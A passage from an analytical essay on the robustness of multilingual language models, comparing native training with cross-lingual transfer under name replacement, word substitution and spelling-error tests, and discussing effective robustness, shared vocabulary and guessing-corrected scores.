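Now suppose that two models depend equally on familiar names, each labeling 95% of familiar entities and 75% of unfamiliar ones correctly. If 80% of the test entities appear in the native model's training data, it scores 91 before replacement and 75 after, a drop of 16 points. If only 20% appear in the transfer model's training data, it scores 79 and then 75, a drop of 4. These hypothetical drops are close to the real averages of 16.7 and 4.4, even though both models in the example handle new names equally well.

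The example shows that the smaller drop under transfer needs no special explanation. Most names in a Breton test file are already new to a model trained on French, so the original test is closer to the altered one than it is for a model trained on Breton. The example does not prove that the real models work this way, because the share of familiar entities in the native setting has not been published.

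It also suggests that the altered scores are more informative than the drops. After shared-entity replacement, the names should be new to each model, even if the sentences differ. The native models score higher there too, averaging about 83 for mBERT and 80 for XLM-R, compared with 72 and 68 for transfer.

### Lower starting scores and effective robustness

A model with a low initial score has fewer points to lose when names are replaced, because it already gets many of the affected names wrong. The Arabic-trained mBERT model scores 45.0 in Farsi, so a drop of 33.6 points, like the native model's, would leave it at 11.4.

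Dividing each drop by the starting score roughly corrects for the transfer models' lower starting scores. With mBERT, native models lose 18.1% of their original score under combined replacement. If transfer models lost the same share, they would drop 13.5 points, about 3 fewer than the native models, but they drop only 4.4. On this assumption, lower starting scores explain about a quarter of the difference between the two drops. Asturian also suggests that something else explains the rest, because its transfer model starts at 90.4, only 3.2 points below the native model, but drops less than half as much.

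Dividing by the starting score assumes that a drop grows in proportion to that score, which may be wrong. A better method is to find out how much models at each starting score usually lose. Taori and colleagues proposed such a measure, effective robustness, for image classifiers in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). It is the score on the altered test minus the score expected from a baseline model that does equally well on the original test:

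effective robustness = altered score − β(original score)

Here β is a curve fitted to a set of baseline models. A positive result means that a model does better on altered data than its original score would predict.

Image classification shows why a baseline is needed. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) compares accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, with accuracy on ImageNetV2, a later reproduction of its validation set. Most models score about 12 percentage points lower on ImageNetV2, but models that do better on ImageNet also tend to do better on ImageNetV2. A high score on ImageNetV2 may therefore only mean that the model is a good classifier in general.

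A researcher could set the baseline for a low-resource language by fine-tuning the same encoder on different amounts of target-language data. Suppose three native Breton models, trained on small, medium and full sets of sentences, score 60, 75 and 90 on the original test and 52, 65 and 78 on the altered one. A model trained on French scores 75 and then 65. These scores match the medium native model's, so the French model's effective robustness is zero, even though its drop of 10 points is smaller than the full native model's drop of 12. If it had scored 70 on the altered test, its effective robustness would be 5 points.

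Scores rarely lie on such a neat line. For image models, the points usually come closer to one after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You* (2024) uses the probit function, while others use the logit, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is accuracy as a fraction. F1 is not an accuracy, so a researcher should first plot the baseline models and check that a line fits.

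The published scores are not enough to estimate this baseline. The 13 native mBERT models all start between 86.7 and 95.8, while most of the transfer models start below 85. A line fitted to such a narrow range would give little more than a guess for a model that starts at 65. Each native model is also tested on a different language.

In the image experiments, training on a random part of the data changed accuracy but not effective robustness, so smaller training sets are useful for drawing the line. This may not hold for NER, because a smaller training file also contains fewer names to memorise. The native and transfer models also have different training data, and a Breton test set resembles the native model's data but not the French model's. *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) examines this situation in images, plotting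 accuracy on one shifted test set against accuracy on two original test sets. The equivalent for Breton would be to record each model's score on an ordinary French test as well. A French model that scores 75 in Breton may score 90 in French, and it is not obvious which score to use as its starting point.

Effective robustness also doesn't show which training method scores higher on altered input, which is what a user most wants to know. Taori and colleagues therefore also measure relative robustness, the change in the altered score that an intervention produces. For replacing native training with transfer, the published mBERT averages give a relative robustness of 70.3 − 75.8, or −5.5 points. This figure is rough because the files differ, but it suggests that native training is the better choice wherever labelled data exist.

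### Shared vocabulary as a cause of transfer

Transfer is possible because the encoder uses the same parameters for both languages. Tokens that appear in both languages also have the same vector. If a model learns from French fine-tuning to treat *Paris* as a place, what it learns carries over directly to a Breton sentence that contains *Paris*. Shared tokens may also help with words that the languages do not share. During pretraining, *Paris* and the digits of a date appear among French words in some texts and Breton words in others, which gives the encoder reference points for aligning the two languages.

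The published correlations cannot establish that shared vocabulary improves transfer, because languages with many words in common are usually alike in other ways. *False Friends Are Not Foes* (Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2025) varied the shared vocabulary while keeping the text the same. The researchers trained 24 small text-generating models, each on English and one other language. In the models with no overlap, they gave every token in the second language a new number. Such a model trained on English and Spanish has separate vectors for the English and Spanish word *actor*, and no sign that the spellings match. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on English and tested them on the other language.

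| Second language | Accuracy, natural overlap (%) | Accuracy, no overlap (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 74.6 | 42.7 |
| German | 69.4 | 35.0 |
| Chinese | 63.3 | 36.4 |
| Arabic | 61.3 | 32.9 |
| Turkish | 49.5 | 37.8 |
| Swahili | 48.2 | 33.8 |

The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, so guessing would score about 33%. Without shared tokens, most of the models do little better than that. Their English scores hardly change, so removing the overlap damaged transfer but not the models in general.

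Kallini and colleagues also tried sharing only half of the overlapping tokens. Tokens with similar meanings in both languages made up only 10–20% of the text but helped more than tokens with different meanings. In Arabic, sharing the half with similar meanings gave 61.1% accuracy, almost as much as sharing all the overlapping tokens, while sharing the other half gave 49.4%. Many of the useful tokens in Arabic and Chinese were English words mixed into the text. Sharing more tokens did not always help, since the Turkish model did best when it shared only those with similar meanings (56.1%).

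Most names keep their meaning across languages, so they should be among the most useful shared tokens. But the direct evidence on NER is weaker than these results suggest. Kallini and colleagues report that Conneau, Wu and colleagues (2020) found only marginal gains from shared vocabulary in bilingual encoders, on NER and other tasks. By contrast, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2023) found that shared vocabulary could help NER and sentence-level tasks but harm tasks that depend on grammar.

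Even grammar can depend on shared tokens, at least in small models. In *Once a Tree, Always a Tree?*, Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models carry a rule from one language to another. The rule is that a verb agrees with its subject, not the nearest noun, as in "dogs on the donkey play". They trained two groups of models on a first language, one with text that contained evidence for the rule and the other with text that didn't. Both groups then continued training on English text in which the verb could be agreeing with either the subject or the nearest noun.

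When the first language was also English, the evidence raised accuracy on a test of agreement by 5.5 points. When Yamaguchi and colleagues gave the second batch of English a separate vocabulary, the gain shrank to 0.8 points, although the grammar was identical. Restoring 1,000 shared tokens raised it to 5.8. With German as the first language, the gains were 1.7 points with full overlap, 2.7 with 1,000 shared tokens and 0.8 with none. These effects are small, and the German gain did not appear on a second test with natural sentences. The researchers also froze the main layers of the network during the English stage, which ordinary fine-tuning does not do. Still, the results suggest that a fairly small shared vocabulary can be enough for transfer.

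The benefit may come from how often a model sees a word in training as much as from the word's meaning. Škrjanec, Winther and colleagues (2026), in *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?*, trained Dutch–English models and controlled which words shared one vector across both languages and which had a separate vector for each. The models predicted words with a shared vector more easily than comparable words found in only one language. This was true both of *winter*, which means the same in both languages, and of words like *brand*, which means "fire" in Dutch. The main cause was frequency, since a shared vector is trained on examples from both languages. All of the models used shared vectors for names, so the experiment cannot show what would happen if names had separate ones. But if frequency also matters for names, a model should handle a Breton name better simply because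 French text also contains it.

Shared vocabulary can help native training too. In *Happiness is Sharing a Vocabulary*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2025) pretrained 16 encoders from scratch and fine-tuned them for NER on WikiANN, using labelled data in each test language. On languages absent from pretraining, the group pretrained on related languages in several scripts averaged an F1 of 63.2 with the usual scripts and 71.5 when all text was in Latin letters.

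To find out why, Jung and colleagues shifted the Latin letters by a different amount in each language, so that *apple* might become *ettpi*. The languages then shared an alphabet but almost no meaningful word pieces. The score was 67.7, about halfway between the other two. Part of the gain seems to come from sharing an alphabet and the rest from sharing longer pieces. Among encoders pretrained on unrelated languages that all use Latin letters, however, the shifted text gave a higher score than the ordinary romanised text, 75.5 to 72.8.

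In these controlled studies, the languages share tokens during pretraining, which helps a model connect them. Manafi and Krishnaswamy (2024) measure a different kind of overlap, counting names that occur in both the fine-tuning data and the test data, which a model could memorise. Arabic and Hindi have an entity overlap of under 5%, but transfer with mBERT still reaches 67.2, probably because pretraining on 104 languages has given the encoder many other connections between the two languages.

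Entity overlap only moderately predicts transfer performance across the 13 language pairs. Its correlation with the original transfer score is 0.49 for mBERT and 0.55 for XLM-R. Sicilian and Malay each share more than 40% of their entities with the source language and score 63.7 and 68.7 with mBERT, while Occitan shares 24% and scores 83.9. Manafi and Krishnaswamy therefore overstate the relationship when they write that NER transfer "depends largely on the overlap".

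### Why more overlap brings a larger drop

Across the 13 transfer pairs, Manafi and Krishnaswamy report a clear correlation between entity overlap and the drop in performance when shared entities are replaced (0.59 for mBERT and 0.83 for XLM-R). They take this as evidence that models partly rely on memorised names, more so where the languages share more of them.

Part of the correlation comes from the test itself, which replaces shared entities and so makes more replacements in pairs that have more of them. In the formula above, the drop is *s*(*a* − *b*), which grows with *s* even if every model has the same gap between familiar and unfamiliar names. A similar correlation would appear if replacement lowered performance for some unrelated reason, such as clumsy grammar around each new name.

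Dividing the drop by the overlap removes much of this effect. In terms of the formula, it leaves *a* − *b*, the advantage that a familiar name has over an unfamiliar one. These are the results for mBERT in the 11 pairs that do not involve Arabic:

| Target language | Entity overlap (%) | Shared-entity drop | Drop per point of overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scots | 25.19 | 7.3 | 0.29 |
| Sicilian | 43.17 | 5.3 | 0.12 |
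| Slovak | 39.55 | 4.5 | 0.11 |
| Asturian | 47.66 | 5.3 | 0.11 |
| Malay | 41.87 | 3.9 | 0.09 |
| Afrikaans | 31.57 | 2.8 | 0.09 |
| Aragonese | 46.26 | 2.6 | 0.06 |
| Welsh | 22.07 | 1.2 | 0.05 |
| Breton | 23.33 | 1.0 | 0.04 |
| Catalan | 36.77 | 1.1 | 0.03 |
| Occitan | 23.61 | 0.4 | 0.02 |

A ratio of 0.29 means that the English-trained model scores about 29 points higher on Scots names it has seen than on those it hasn't. In Catalan the difference is about 3 points. Scots has less overlap than Catalan, but its drop per point of overlap is nearly ten times as large, so the amount of overlap does not explain how much a model depends on familiar names.

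In these 11 pairs, the ratio has almost no correlation with overlap for mBERT (0.01). The correlation is still 0.67 for XLM-R, so there may be a real effect with that encoder. Asturian has both the highest overlap and the highest XLM-R ratio (0.15), and contributes a good deal to this result. The Scots ratio falls to 0.07 with XLM-R, whose pretraining did not include Scots.

These ratios are rough because they are based on the assumption that the published overlap equals the share of entities replaced, which the Farsi result makes doubtful. A log of the actual replacements would allow a much better estimate.

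### A fairer comparison

Researchers should test both models on the same altered file. To make one for Breton, they would first check the entities in the test file against the Breton and French training files to find names that occur in neither. They would then replace every test entity with such a name, matching the original's type and number of words. A small test file won't contain enough such names, so most would have to come from a list that has also been checked against both training files.

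Scoring the entities in four groups would then show what each model depends on. If familiarity with names explains everything, the drops should look like this:

| Original name occurs in | Native Breton model | Model trained on French |
|---|---|---|
| Both training files | large drop | large drop |
| Breton training file only | large drop | little or none |
| French training file only | little or none | large drop |
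| Neither training file | little or none | little or none |

Recall is the better score here because F1 also counts wrongly predicted entities, which belong to no group. The first row tests the explanation that Manafi and Krishnaswamy prefer. Both models have seen these names, so a smaller drop for the French-trained model would be evidence that it had learned something more general from its training. If recall falls in the last row, the replacement names are harder than the originals for reasons other than familiarity.

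Context words can go through the same four groups. The substitutes should be chosen once for both models, preferably with a Breton speaker's help.

The amount of labelled data needs to match as well. One French model should be trained on the same number of sentences as the Breton model, and a second on all the French data available. If only the second is more robust than the Breton model, the benefit comes from having more labels, and more Breton labels might have the same effect. Native models trained on smaller sets of Breton sentences would provide the baseline for effective robustness.

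The researcher can draw test sentences at random with replacement many times. For each draw, they recalculate all four scores (each model on the original and altered text) and the difference between the two models' drops in score. The spread of these differences gives the margin of error. Using the same sentences for both models removes much of the noise from some sentences being harder than others. The researcher also needs several sets of replacement names, because one set could happen to suit one model.

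A much easier experiment could reuse the files from the 2024 study, with no new training data or name lists. Each model would label the altered test file made for the other. The native Hindi model should lose almost nothing on the file made for Arabic transfer, if that file is nearly unchanged. The Arabic-trained model may well lose little on the file where the native model lost 20 points, since it never learned the Hindi names that the procedure removed. A small drop there would show that the model does not depend on those names. But it scored 67.2 on the original text, so it would already have missed or mislabelled many of them.

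## What changed words do to sentence-level prediction

Transfer gave smaller drops than native training in NER, but not in section-title prediction, where a model picks the title of a Wikipedia passage from four candidates. When Manafi and Krishnaswamy applied shared-context replacement to the passages, mBERT's accuracy fell by an average of 5.38 points after native training and 5.54 after transfer. With XLM-R, the average drops were 7.57 and 9.52 points, respectively. All four drops are statistically significant (p < 0.001).

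The table gives accuracy before and after replacement, in order of how many passages each native model had for training:

| Target language | Native training passages (approx.) | mBERT, native | mBERT, transfer | XLM-R, native | XLM-R, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sicilian | 1,100 | 64.3 → 57.1 | 71.0 → 66.2 | 40.0 → 39.0 | 60.7 → 46.8 |
| Aragonese | 4,100 | 83.4 → 76.8 | 86.1 → 76.3 | 72.6 → 59.4 | 77.0 → 55.0 |
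| Scots | 4,100 | 88.6 → 80.8 | 85.7 → 76.2 | 71.5 → 60.2 | 75.5 → 62.5 |
| Breton | 6,500 | 71.1 → 66.1 | 66.6 → 63.1 | 59.3 → 55.2 | 59.3 → 54.0 |
| Occitan | 11,000 | 79.1 → 75.2 | 76.6 → 71.9 | 67.0 → 61.3 | 66.5 → 59.1 |
| Welsh | 12,200 | 76.6 → 73.5 | 67.5 → 63.6 | 72.1 → 67.3 | 61.7 → 58.8 |
| Afrikaans | 23,800 | 81.3 → 74.3 | 78.5 → 71.6 | 76.8 → 66.9 | 75.4 → 71.6 |
| Hindi | 34,100 | 73.8 → 72.5 | 63.6 → 63.0 | 77.8 → 77.1 | 75.8 → 75.0 |
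| Malay | 48,200 | 82.7 → 71.8 | 79.9 → 68.4 | 80.3 → 62.4 | 78.3 → 58.4 |
| Slovak | 48,900 | 83.5 → 78.5 | 80.3 → 75.6 | 82.3 → 75.1 | 80.3 → 73.3 |
| Asturian | 68,400 | 85.2 → 78.4 | 84.1 → 77.5 | 80.3 → 68.0 | 76.7 → 59.6 |
| Farsi | 80,000 | 81.6 → 79.1 | 79.3 → 77.1 | 81.0 → 76.5 | 78.0 → 73.9 |
| Catalan | 80,000 | 85.9 → 83.0 | 79.3 → 75.9 | 83.9 → 78.0 | 72.8 → 66.2 |

One reason for the change is that transfer models start with much better scores here than in NER. On the original passages, they average 76.8% with mBERT, compared with 79.8% for native models, and 72.2% with XLM-R, compared with 72.7%. In NER, transfer models started 18 to 20 points behind native models, so they had fewer correct answers to lose.

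On the altered passages, native training still does better in 12 of the 13 languages with mBERT and in 10 with XLM-R.

### Which words changed?

Transfer performance tends to drop more for language pairs that share more words. Malay shares 36% of its words with Indonesian and loses 11.5 points with mBERT and 19.9 with XLM-R. Hindi shares 2% with Arabic and loses less than a point with either encoder. Across the 13 pairs, the correlation between overlap and drop is 0.85 for mBERT and 0.78 for XLM-R. As with entity overlap, part of this correlation comes from the procedure.

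The native Hindi result is harder to explain. The Hindi model trained on about 34,000 Hindi passages, so most ordinary words in the Hindi test file should also occur in the training file, and the program should have replaced them. Yet the model lost only 1.3 points with mBERT and 0.7 with XLM-R, about as little as the Arabic-trained models. In NER, the native Hindi mBERT model lost 7.7 points under the same kind of replacement.

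The native and transfer drops are also correlated across all the languages, at 0.90 for mBERT and 0.73 for XLM-R, perhaps because both models in each pair received the same altered passages, in which only words shared with the source language had changed. Manafi and Krishnaswamy describe the procedure differently, saying that they counted native overlap between a language's own training and test files. But they also imply that this overlap is low for Breton and Hindi, which would be strange for two files in the same language.

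Comparing the altered files would show whether they are the same. If they are, section-title prediction compares native training and transfer more fairly than NER does, and it shows no advantage for transfer.

### When transfer beats native training

In Manafi and Krishnaswamy's section-title scores on unaltered passages, transfer beats native training in Sicilian and Aragonese with both encoders. With XLM-R, it also beats native training in Scots and ties with it in Breton. These scores contradict the paper's claim that transfer never reaches the performance of native training.

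These are the four languages with the least training data for the task. The Sicilian model was trained on about 1,100 passages and the Italian-trained one on 80,000, roughly 70 times as many. Other factors also matter. Occitan and Welsh have similar amounts of data, but XLM-R transfer is only half a point behind in Occitan and more than 10 points behind in Welsh. French is a much closer relative of Occitan than English is of Welsh.

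Some of these leads could be due to chance. The Sicilian test set has about 280 passages, and the mBERT lead of 6.7 points there is within the sampling error for a set that small. The 2.7-point lead in Aragonese is also within sampling error, but XLM-R's 20.7-point lead in Sicilian is far too large to be due to chance. Training Catalan models on 1,000, 4,000 and 10,000 passages and comparing each with the Spanish-trained model would show roughly how much labelled data a natively trained model needs to outperform the Spanish-trained one.

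Transfer does not always keep its advantage over the native model after words are replaced. In Sicilian, it stays ahead by 9.1 points with mBERT and 7.8 with XLM-R. In Aragonese, the Spanish-trained XLM-R model falls from 77.0% to 55.0%, the largest drop in the table, and scores below the native model.

### The 25% floor

The native Sicilian XLM-R model has one of the smallest drops in the table, from 40.0% to 39.0%, or about three passages out of 280. One would expect a small drop from a model that has learned little, and this one started only about 15 points above the 25% or so that random guessing scores.

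Suppose that a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the passages and guesses on the rest:

accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4

At 40.0% accuracy, *k* is 20%, meaning the model really solves only one passage in five. Even if replacement kept it from solving any of those passages, its accuracy would fall by no more than 15 points. The Italian-trained XLM-R model loses 13.9 points but still scores higher on the altered passages, 46.8% to 39.0%.

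XLM-R's pretraining data lacks Sicilian, but that only partly explains the native model's weak result, because XLM-R reaches an F1 of 90.5 on Sicilian NER after native training. Manafi and Krishnaswamy suggest that NER can draw on names that Italian and Sicilian share, while choosing a title depends on more ordinary words.

### Random substitutes

In the transfer setting, Manafi and Krishnaswamy found that randomly chosen substitutes, used as a control, hurt mBERT more than similar words did. For native training, they write that both models do worse under "this perturbation" than under "the other one", but don't make clear which is which. Elsewhere they describe the native drops as similar. They published the results only as a plot, so there are no exact figures to check these descriptions against.

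They conclude that the similarity of the substitutes doesn't seem to matter and that the task relies heavily on memorised words. A simpler explanation for the similar drops is that many of the "similar" words were poor substitutes, such as *parted* for *population*, and may have hurt performance about as much as random words did.

The control also does not distinguish memorisation from ordinary reading, because a passage that loses its most informative words is harder to title whether or not the model was trained on those words.

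### Spelling errors from Wikipedia edits

A misspelling damages a word's form, but a reader can usually still recognize the word. Creating misspellings also requires no training file, so researchers can test native and transfer models on exactly the same altered text.

In *Robustification of Multilingual Language Models to Real-world Noise in Crosslingual Zero-shot Settings*, Cooper Stickland, Sengupta and colleagues (2022) collected errors from Wikipedia's edit history. They compared consecutive versions of each article and kept pairs of sentences that differed by fewer than five tokens. From these pairs they built a list of correct words, the wrong forms editors had fixed, and how often each occurred. In their Spanish example, *de* ("of") most often becomes *del* ("of the"), sometimes *se*, and occasionally *dë*. The list therefore contains grammatical slips and wrong words as well as typing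 errors.

A program then replaced one to four words in each test sentence, up to a limit for each language. Language experts set the limits by reading altered flight requests and judging whether a hurried or non-native writer might have produced them. They accepted errors in up to 20% of the words in German, 10% in French and Spanish, and 5% in Hindi. The researchers left out Chinese and Japanese because too many of the altered sentences looked unrealistic.

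mBERT and XLM-R were fine-tuned on English only. Intent classification means deciding what a user wants, such as finding a flight. Slot labelling marks details word by word, such as the departure city, much as NER does. Language inference means judging whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

| Task | Kind of output | XLM-R | mBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent, flight requests | one answer per text | 90.7 → 89.6 | 86.3 → 85.4 |
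| Intent, voice-assistant requests | one answer per text | 92.9 → 90.5 | 78.7 → 75.4 |
| Language inference | one answer per text | 76.7 → 74.4 | 70.8 → 68.4 |
| Slots, flight requests | a label per word | 71.5 → 62.3 | 65.0 → 55.2 |
| Slots, voice-assistant requests | a label per word | 68.0 → 61.6 | 59.1 → 53.7 |
| NER | a label per word | 74.1 → 69.5 | 73.9 → 69.4 |

On average, accuracy on the sentence-level tasks fell by about 2 points, and F1 on the labelling tasks fell by 6.6. Accuracy and F1 measure different things, but the flight requests allow a good comparison because both tasks use the same sentences with the same errors. On those requests, XLM-R lost about 1 point of accuracy on intent classification and about 9 points of F1 on slot labelling.

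The averages for flight requests and inference include English, the language of the training data. XLM-R's English slot score for flight requests fell by 13.8 points, from 96.0 to 82.2. In the other four languages, the average drop was 5.5 points for slots and 1.0 for intents. Slot scores therefore still fell more than intent scores under transfer, but the difference was smaller than in the overall averages.

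Low starting scores are a problem here too. Both encoders did slightly better on inference in Hindi after the errors were added. Their starting inference scores were lowest in Hindi, and the Hindi error list was the shortest used, with about 40,000 entries.

### How a misspelling breaks up a word

mBERT's tokeniser reads a word from left to right and takes the longest piece in its vocabulary each time. If *journalist* has its own entry, it becomes one token, with a vector that pretraining has adjusted over many examples. *Jounralist* has no entry, and might become *jo*, *un*, *ral* and *ist*. Most of these pieces have nothing to do with journalism, so the encoder must recover the meaning from an unfamiliar combination and from the words around it.

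This does more harm when every word needs a label than when the whole sentence gets one. A label based on the word's first piece now depends on *jo*, while a sentence classifier can still use the undamaged words. Cooper Stickland and colleagues similarly suggest that a sentence-level model, unlike a labelling model, can ignore a damaged token.

In low-resource languages, tokenizers often split even correctly spelled words into several short pieces. A typing error in such a word may change only one or two pieces, or it may destroy the only piece that carried much meaning. Counting the pieces before and after each error would show how much the splitting changes in each language.

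Broken-up words cannot explain the whole loss. Cooper Stickland and colleagues also tested CANINE, an encoder that reads individual characters and has no subword vocabulary. Its slot score on English flight requests fell from 92.2 to 78.5, almost the same drop as XLM-R's. In the other languages it scored only 20 to 32 on the original text, so its small drops there mean little. Some of the errors are real words, such as *del* for *de*, which can change a sentence without producing unusual subword pieces.

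Encoders that read text as an image also avoid subwords. Tang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested one on English in *Beyond Clean Accuracy*, and it lost much less accuracy than BERT when the text contained typing errors. It was worse on clean text, averaging 61.4% on language inference at a learning rate where BERT reached about 77%. But under heavy errors it could overtake models that read tokens, so its lower starting score doesn't fully explain its smaller loss.

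### Why language inference lost most in another study

Aliakbarzadeh, Flek and Karimi (2025), in *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data*, also took errors from Wikipedia edits but found a different ranking of tasks by how far scores fell. They tested nine models, from mBERT to a 13-billion-parameter version of mT5. In eight of them, scores fell more on language inference than on NER. The ninth, BLOOM, lost 8.3 points on NER and 5.4 on inference. Scores on intent classification fell by less than 1 point in all nine.

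The texts did not contain equal numbers of errors. The program altered up to 20% of the words, with a maximum of four, so long texts received more errors than short ones. The inference items averaged between 20 and 31 words, depending on the language, and most NER sentences had fewer than ten. These are the averages for XLM-R:

| Task | Errors per text | Original score | Altered score | Drop | Drop per error |
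|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language inference | 3.3 | 79.9 | 73.7 | 6.1 | 1.8 |
| NER | 0.8 | 88.2 | 84.8 | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| Intent classification | 1.2 | 98.9 | 98.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

NER is the most sensitive task per error. Cooper Stickland and colleagues found the same, with effects of similar size. They limited errors in inference items to 5% of the words because their experts found higher rates unrealistic in longer texts. That usually meant one error per item, and XLM-R lost 2.3 points. On NER, where the short sentences also had about one error each, it lost 4.7 points.

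The division is crude because a fourth error in a text may do more or less harm than the first. The NER errors also came from a program that imitates typing mistakes, since names rarely appear among Wikipedia's corrected misspellings. Giving every text exactly one error, then exactly two, would be a better test.

One error does more harm in inference than in intent classification, and the number of errors does not explain the difference. A request to play an album usually contains several clues, such as *play*, *album* and a title, so the model can still identify the intent if it loses one. An inference item often depends on a single word. If one sentence says that a committee approved a plan and the other says that it rejected the plan, a model can ignore a misspelled *committee* but not a damaged *approved*. An error can even change the correct answer, which the experts who checked the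 altered inference items noticed at higher rates.

The kinds of words affected may also explain why English lost the most on inference, 9.6 points with XLM-R compared with 3.5 to 6.7 in the other languages. English items received more errors, nearly four each. About 4,500 of these errors were in verbs, roughly twice as many as in German, French or Spanish.

### Choosing the words that matter

A researcher can estimate which words a prediction depends on and alter those, rather than choosing words at random. Chrabąszcz, Lorenc and Seweryn (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models*, did this for Polish texts such as product reviews and contract clauses. They trained a small classifier on each task and ranked the words using SHAP, which estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the classifier's answer. They then damaged the highest-ranked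 words and gave the altered text to larger models. They used the small classifier as a proxy because running SHAP on a large model takes far more computing power.

Damaging the words that SHAP ranked as most important changed more of the small classifiers' answers than damaging random words. Keyboard errors in the top-ranked word made the RoBERTa classifier get about 5% of its previously correct answers wrong, and errors in the top ten words raised that to about 25%. Rankings from a simpler method, based on the classifier's gradients, were hardly better than random choice.

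The effect also depended on the type of error. Keyboard errors made 17.5% of the language model Mistral 7B's correct answers on product reviews wrong, while leaving out Polish accent marks did so for only 2.7%. Because these changes targeted the most important words, the resulting drop in accuracy is not comparable with one from random errors. Chrabąszcz and colleagues acknowledge that altering these words can make a text hard for people to understand.

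### Spelling errors and the two kinds of training

Results on spelling errors also allow a comparison of transfer with training in the test language. Cooper Stickland and colleagues trained on English only, while Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues trained each model on labelled data in all the languages of the task. On voice-assistant requests in Spanish, French and Hindi, XLM-R lost an average of 3.1 points on intents after English-only training and 0.7 after training on all the languages. On NER in German, Spanish, French and Turkish, it lost just over 5 points after English-only training and 3.4 after training on all the languages.

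Transfer models therefore lost more points in both tasks, the opposite of the pattern under shared-entity replacement. This gives limited support to the view that transfer looked robust in NER largely because of how the procedure chose what to replace. The two groups of researchers used different errors and translations, and training on several languages at once is not quite the same as native training. Testing both kinds of model on the same misspelled test set would be easy and much more convincing.

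### Typing errors in generative models

Errors from Wikipedia are realistic, but small languages have few edits to draw on. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, instead built MulTypo, a program that imitates typing on the keyboard of each of 12 languages. It works as follows:

1. Multiply the number of words by the chosen error rate to get the number of errors.
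2. Pick a word at random, with a probability proportional to the square root of its length. Skip numerals and number words.
3. Pick a position in the word. The first letter is never chosen, and later letters are more likely than earlier ones.
4. Replace, delete or swap a letter (28.25% of the time each), or insert one (15.25%). Replacements and insertions come from the next key to the left or right. Swaps involve only letters that a trained typist would type with different hands.
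5. Halve the word's chance of being picked again, and repeat until the text has enough errors.

At least 15 people per language compared MulTypo's sentences with ones whose errors were made without regard to the keyboard. They judged MulTypo's sentences natural significantly more often in all of the 12 languages except Arabic. English readers still rated an average of only 10 of MulTypo's 15 sentences as natural, perhaps because some had errors in 40% or 70% of their words.

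Zhao and colleagues tested 18 open generative models from the Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, with 1 to 13 billion parameters. They conclude that language inference is fairly robust and that maths problems are among the most sensitive tasks. These scores for one Gemma model with 4 billion parameters, averaged over English, German, French and Hindi, make that less certain:

| Task | Score from guessing | Errors in 10% of words | Errors in 70% of words | Share of score above guessing kept |
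|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language inference | 33.3 | 55.8 | 43.2 | 44% |
| Reading comprehension | 25 | 76.6 | 61.9 | 71% |
| Exam questions | 25 | 43.4 | 31.3 | 34% |
| Maths word problems | about 0 | 53.8 | 38.8 | 72% |

The scores all drop by 12 to 15 points, but a model can get a third of the inference items right by guessing and can hardly ever guess the answer to a maths problem. Corrected for guessing, the inference score falls by more than half and the maths score by about a quarter. These results come from only one model, and a model that does not know an answer may not guess evenly among the options. Still, part of the apparent robustness of inference comes from the high score a model can get by guessing.

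The source of the errors also matters. With errors in 70% of the words, the same model scored 38.8 on maths problems when the errors came from MulTypo and 16.4 when they came from the Wikipedia list that Aliakbarzadeh and colleagues compiled. That list sometimes replaces a word with another real word with a different meaning. MulTypo also leaves numbers unchanged, which maths problems depend on.

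Results by language vary between model families. This table shows the percentage of the original score that was lost at a 10% error rate, averaged over all the tasks available in each language:

| Language | Gemma | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.0 | 5.6 | 3.0 |
| German | 1.5 | 4.0 | 6.4 |
| French | 2.8 | 3.3 | 6.3 |
| Greek | −0.2 | 6.5 | 5.1 |
| Russian | 11.9 | 4.7 | 15.8 |
| Arabic | 9.7 | 5.5 | 6.9 |
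| Hindi | 9.4 | 10.0 | 8.6 |
| Bengali | 10.6 | 17.5 | 5.9 |

(A negative figure means that the score rose.)

Zhao and colleagues write that English is consistently the most robust language, but with Qwen four other languages lose a smaller share than English. Hindi is the only language that loses more than 8% in every model family. Some of the variation may come from the tasks, which differ between languages. The pattern is clearer on a harder set of competition maths problems, where Qwen models generally lost more accuracy in Russian and Bengali than in English, German and French.

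Larger models usually lost a smaller share of their scores. At a 10% error rate, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% and the largest lost 3.7%, but Qwen showed no such trend. Adding more worked examples to the prompt raised scores but did not shrink the gap between clean and misspelled text.

### New names and numbers in maths problems

Changing a name in a maths problem doesn't affect the answer. In *MGSM-Pro*, Xu, Uemura and colleagues (2026) turned 248 word problems into templates in nine languages and made five new versions of each. Native speakers checked the templates and supplied local names, such as *Zainabu* in place of *Carla* in Swahili. Some versions have new names, some have new numbers, and some also include an irrelevant sentence. When the numbers change, a formula in each template calculates the new correct answer.

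These are average accuracies over the nine languages:

| Model | Original | New names | New numbers | New numbers and an irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 90.2 | 89.1 | 86.2 | 85.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.4 | 84.7 | 72.7 | 71.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 80.6 | 79.5 | 74.2 | 70.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 79.5 | 79.1 | 65.9 | 63.5 |

Changing only the names barely affected sentence-level scores. Even in Twi, a language of Ghana and the hardest of the nine for these models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash scored slightly higher with new names. In named entity recognition (NER), where the model has to label the names themselves, new names often lowered scores by 10 points or more.

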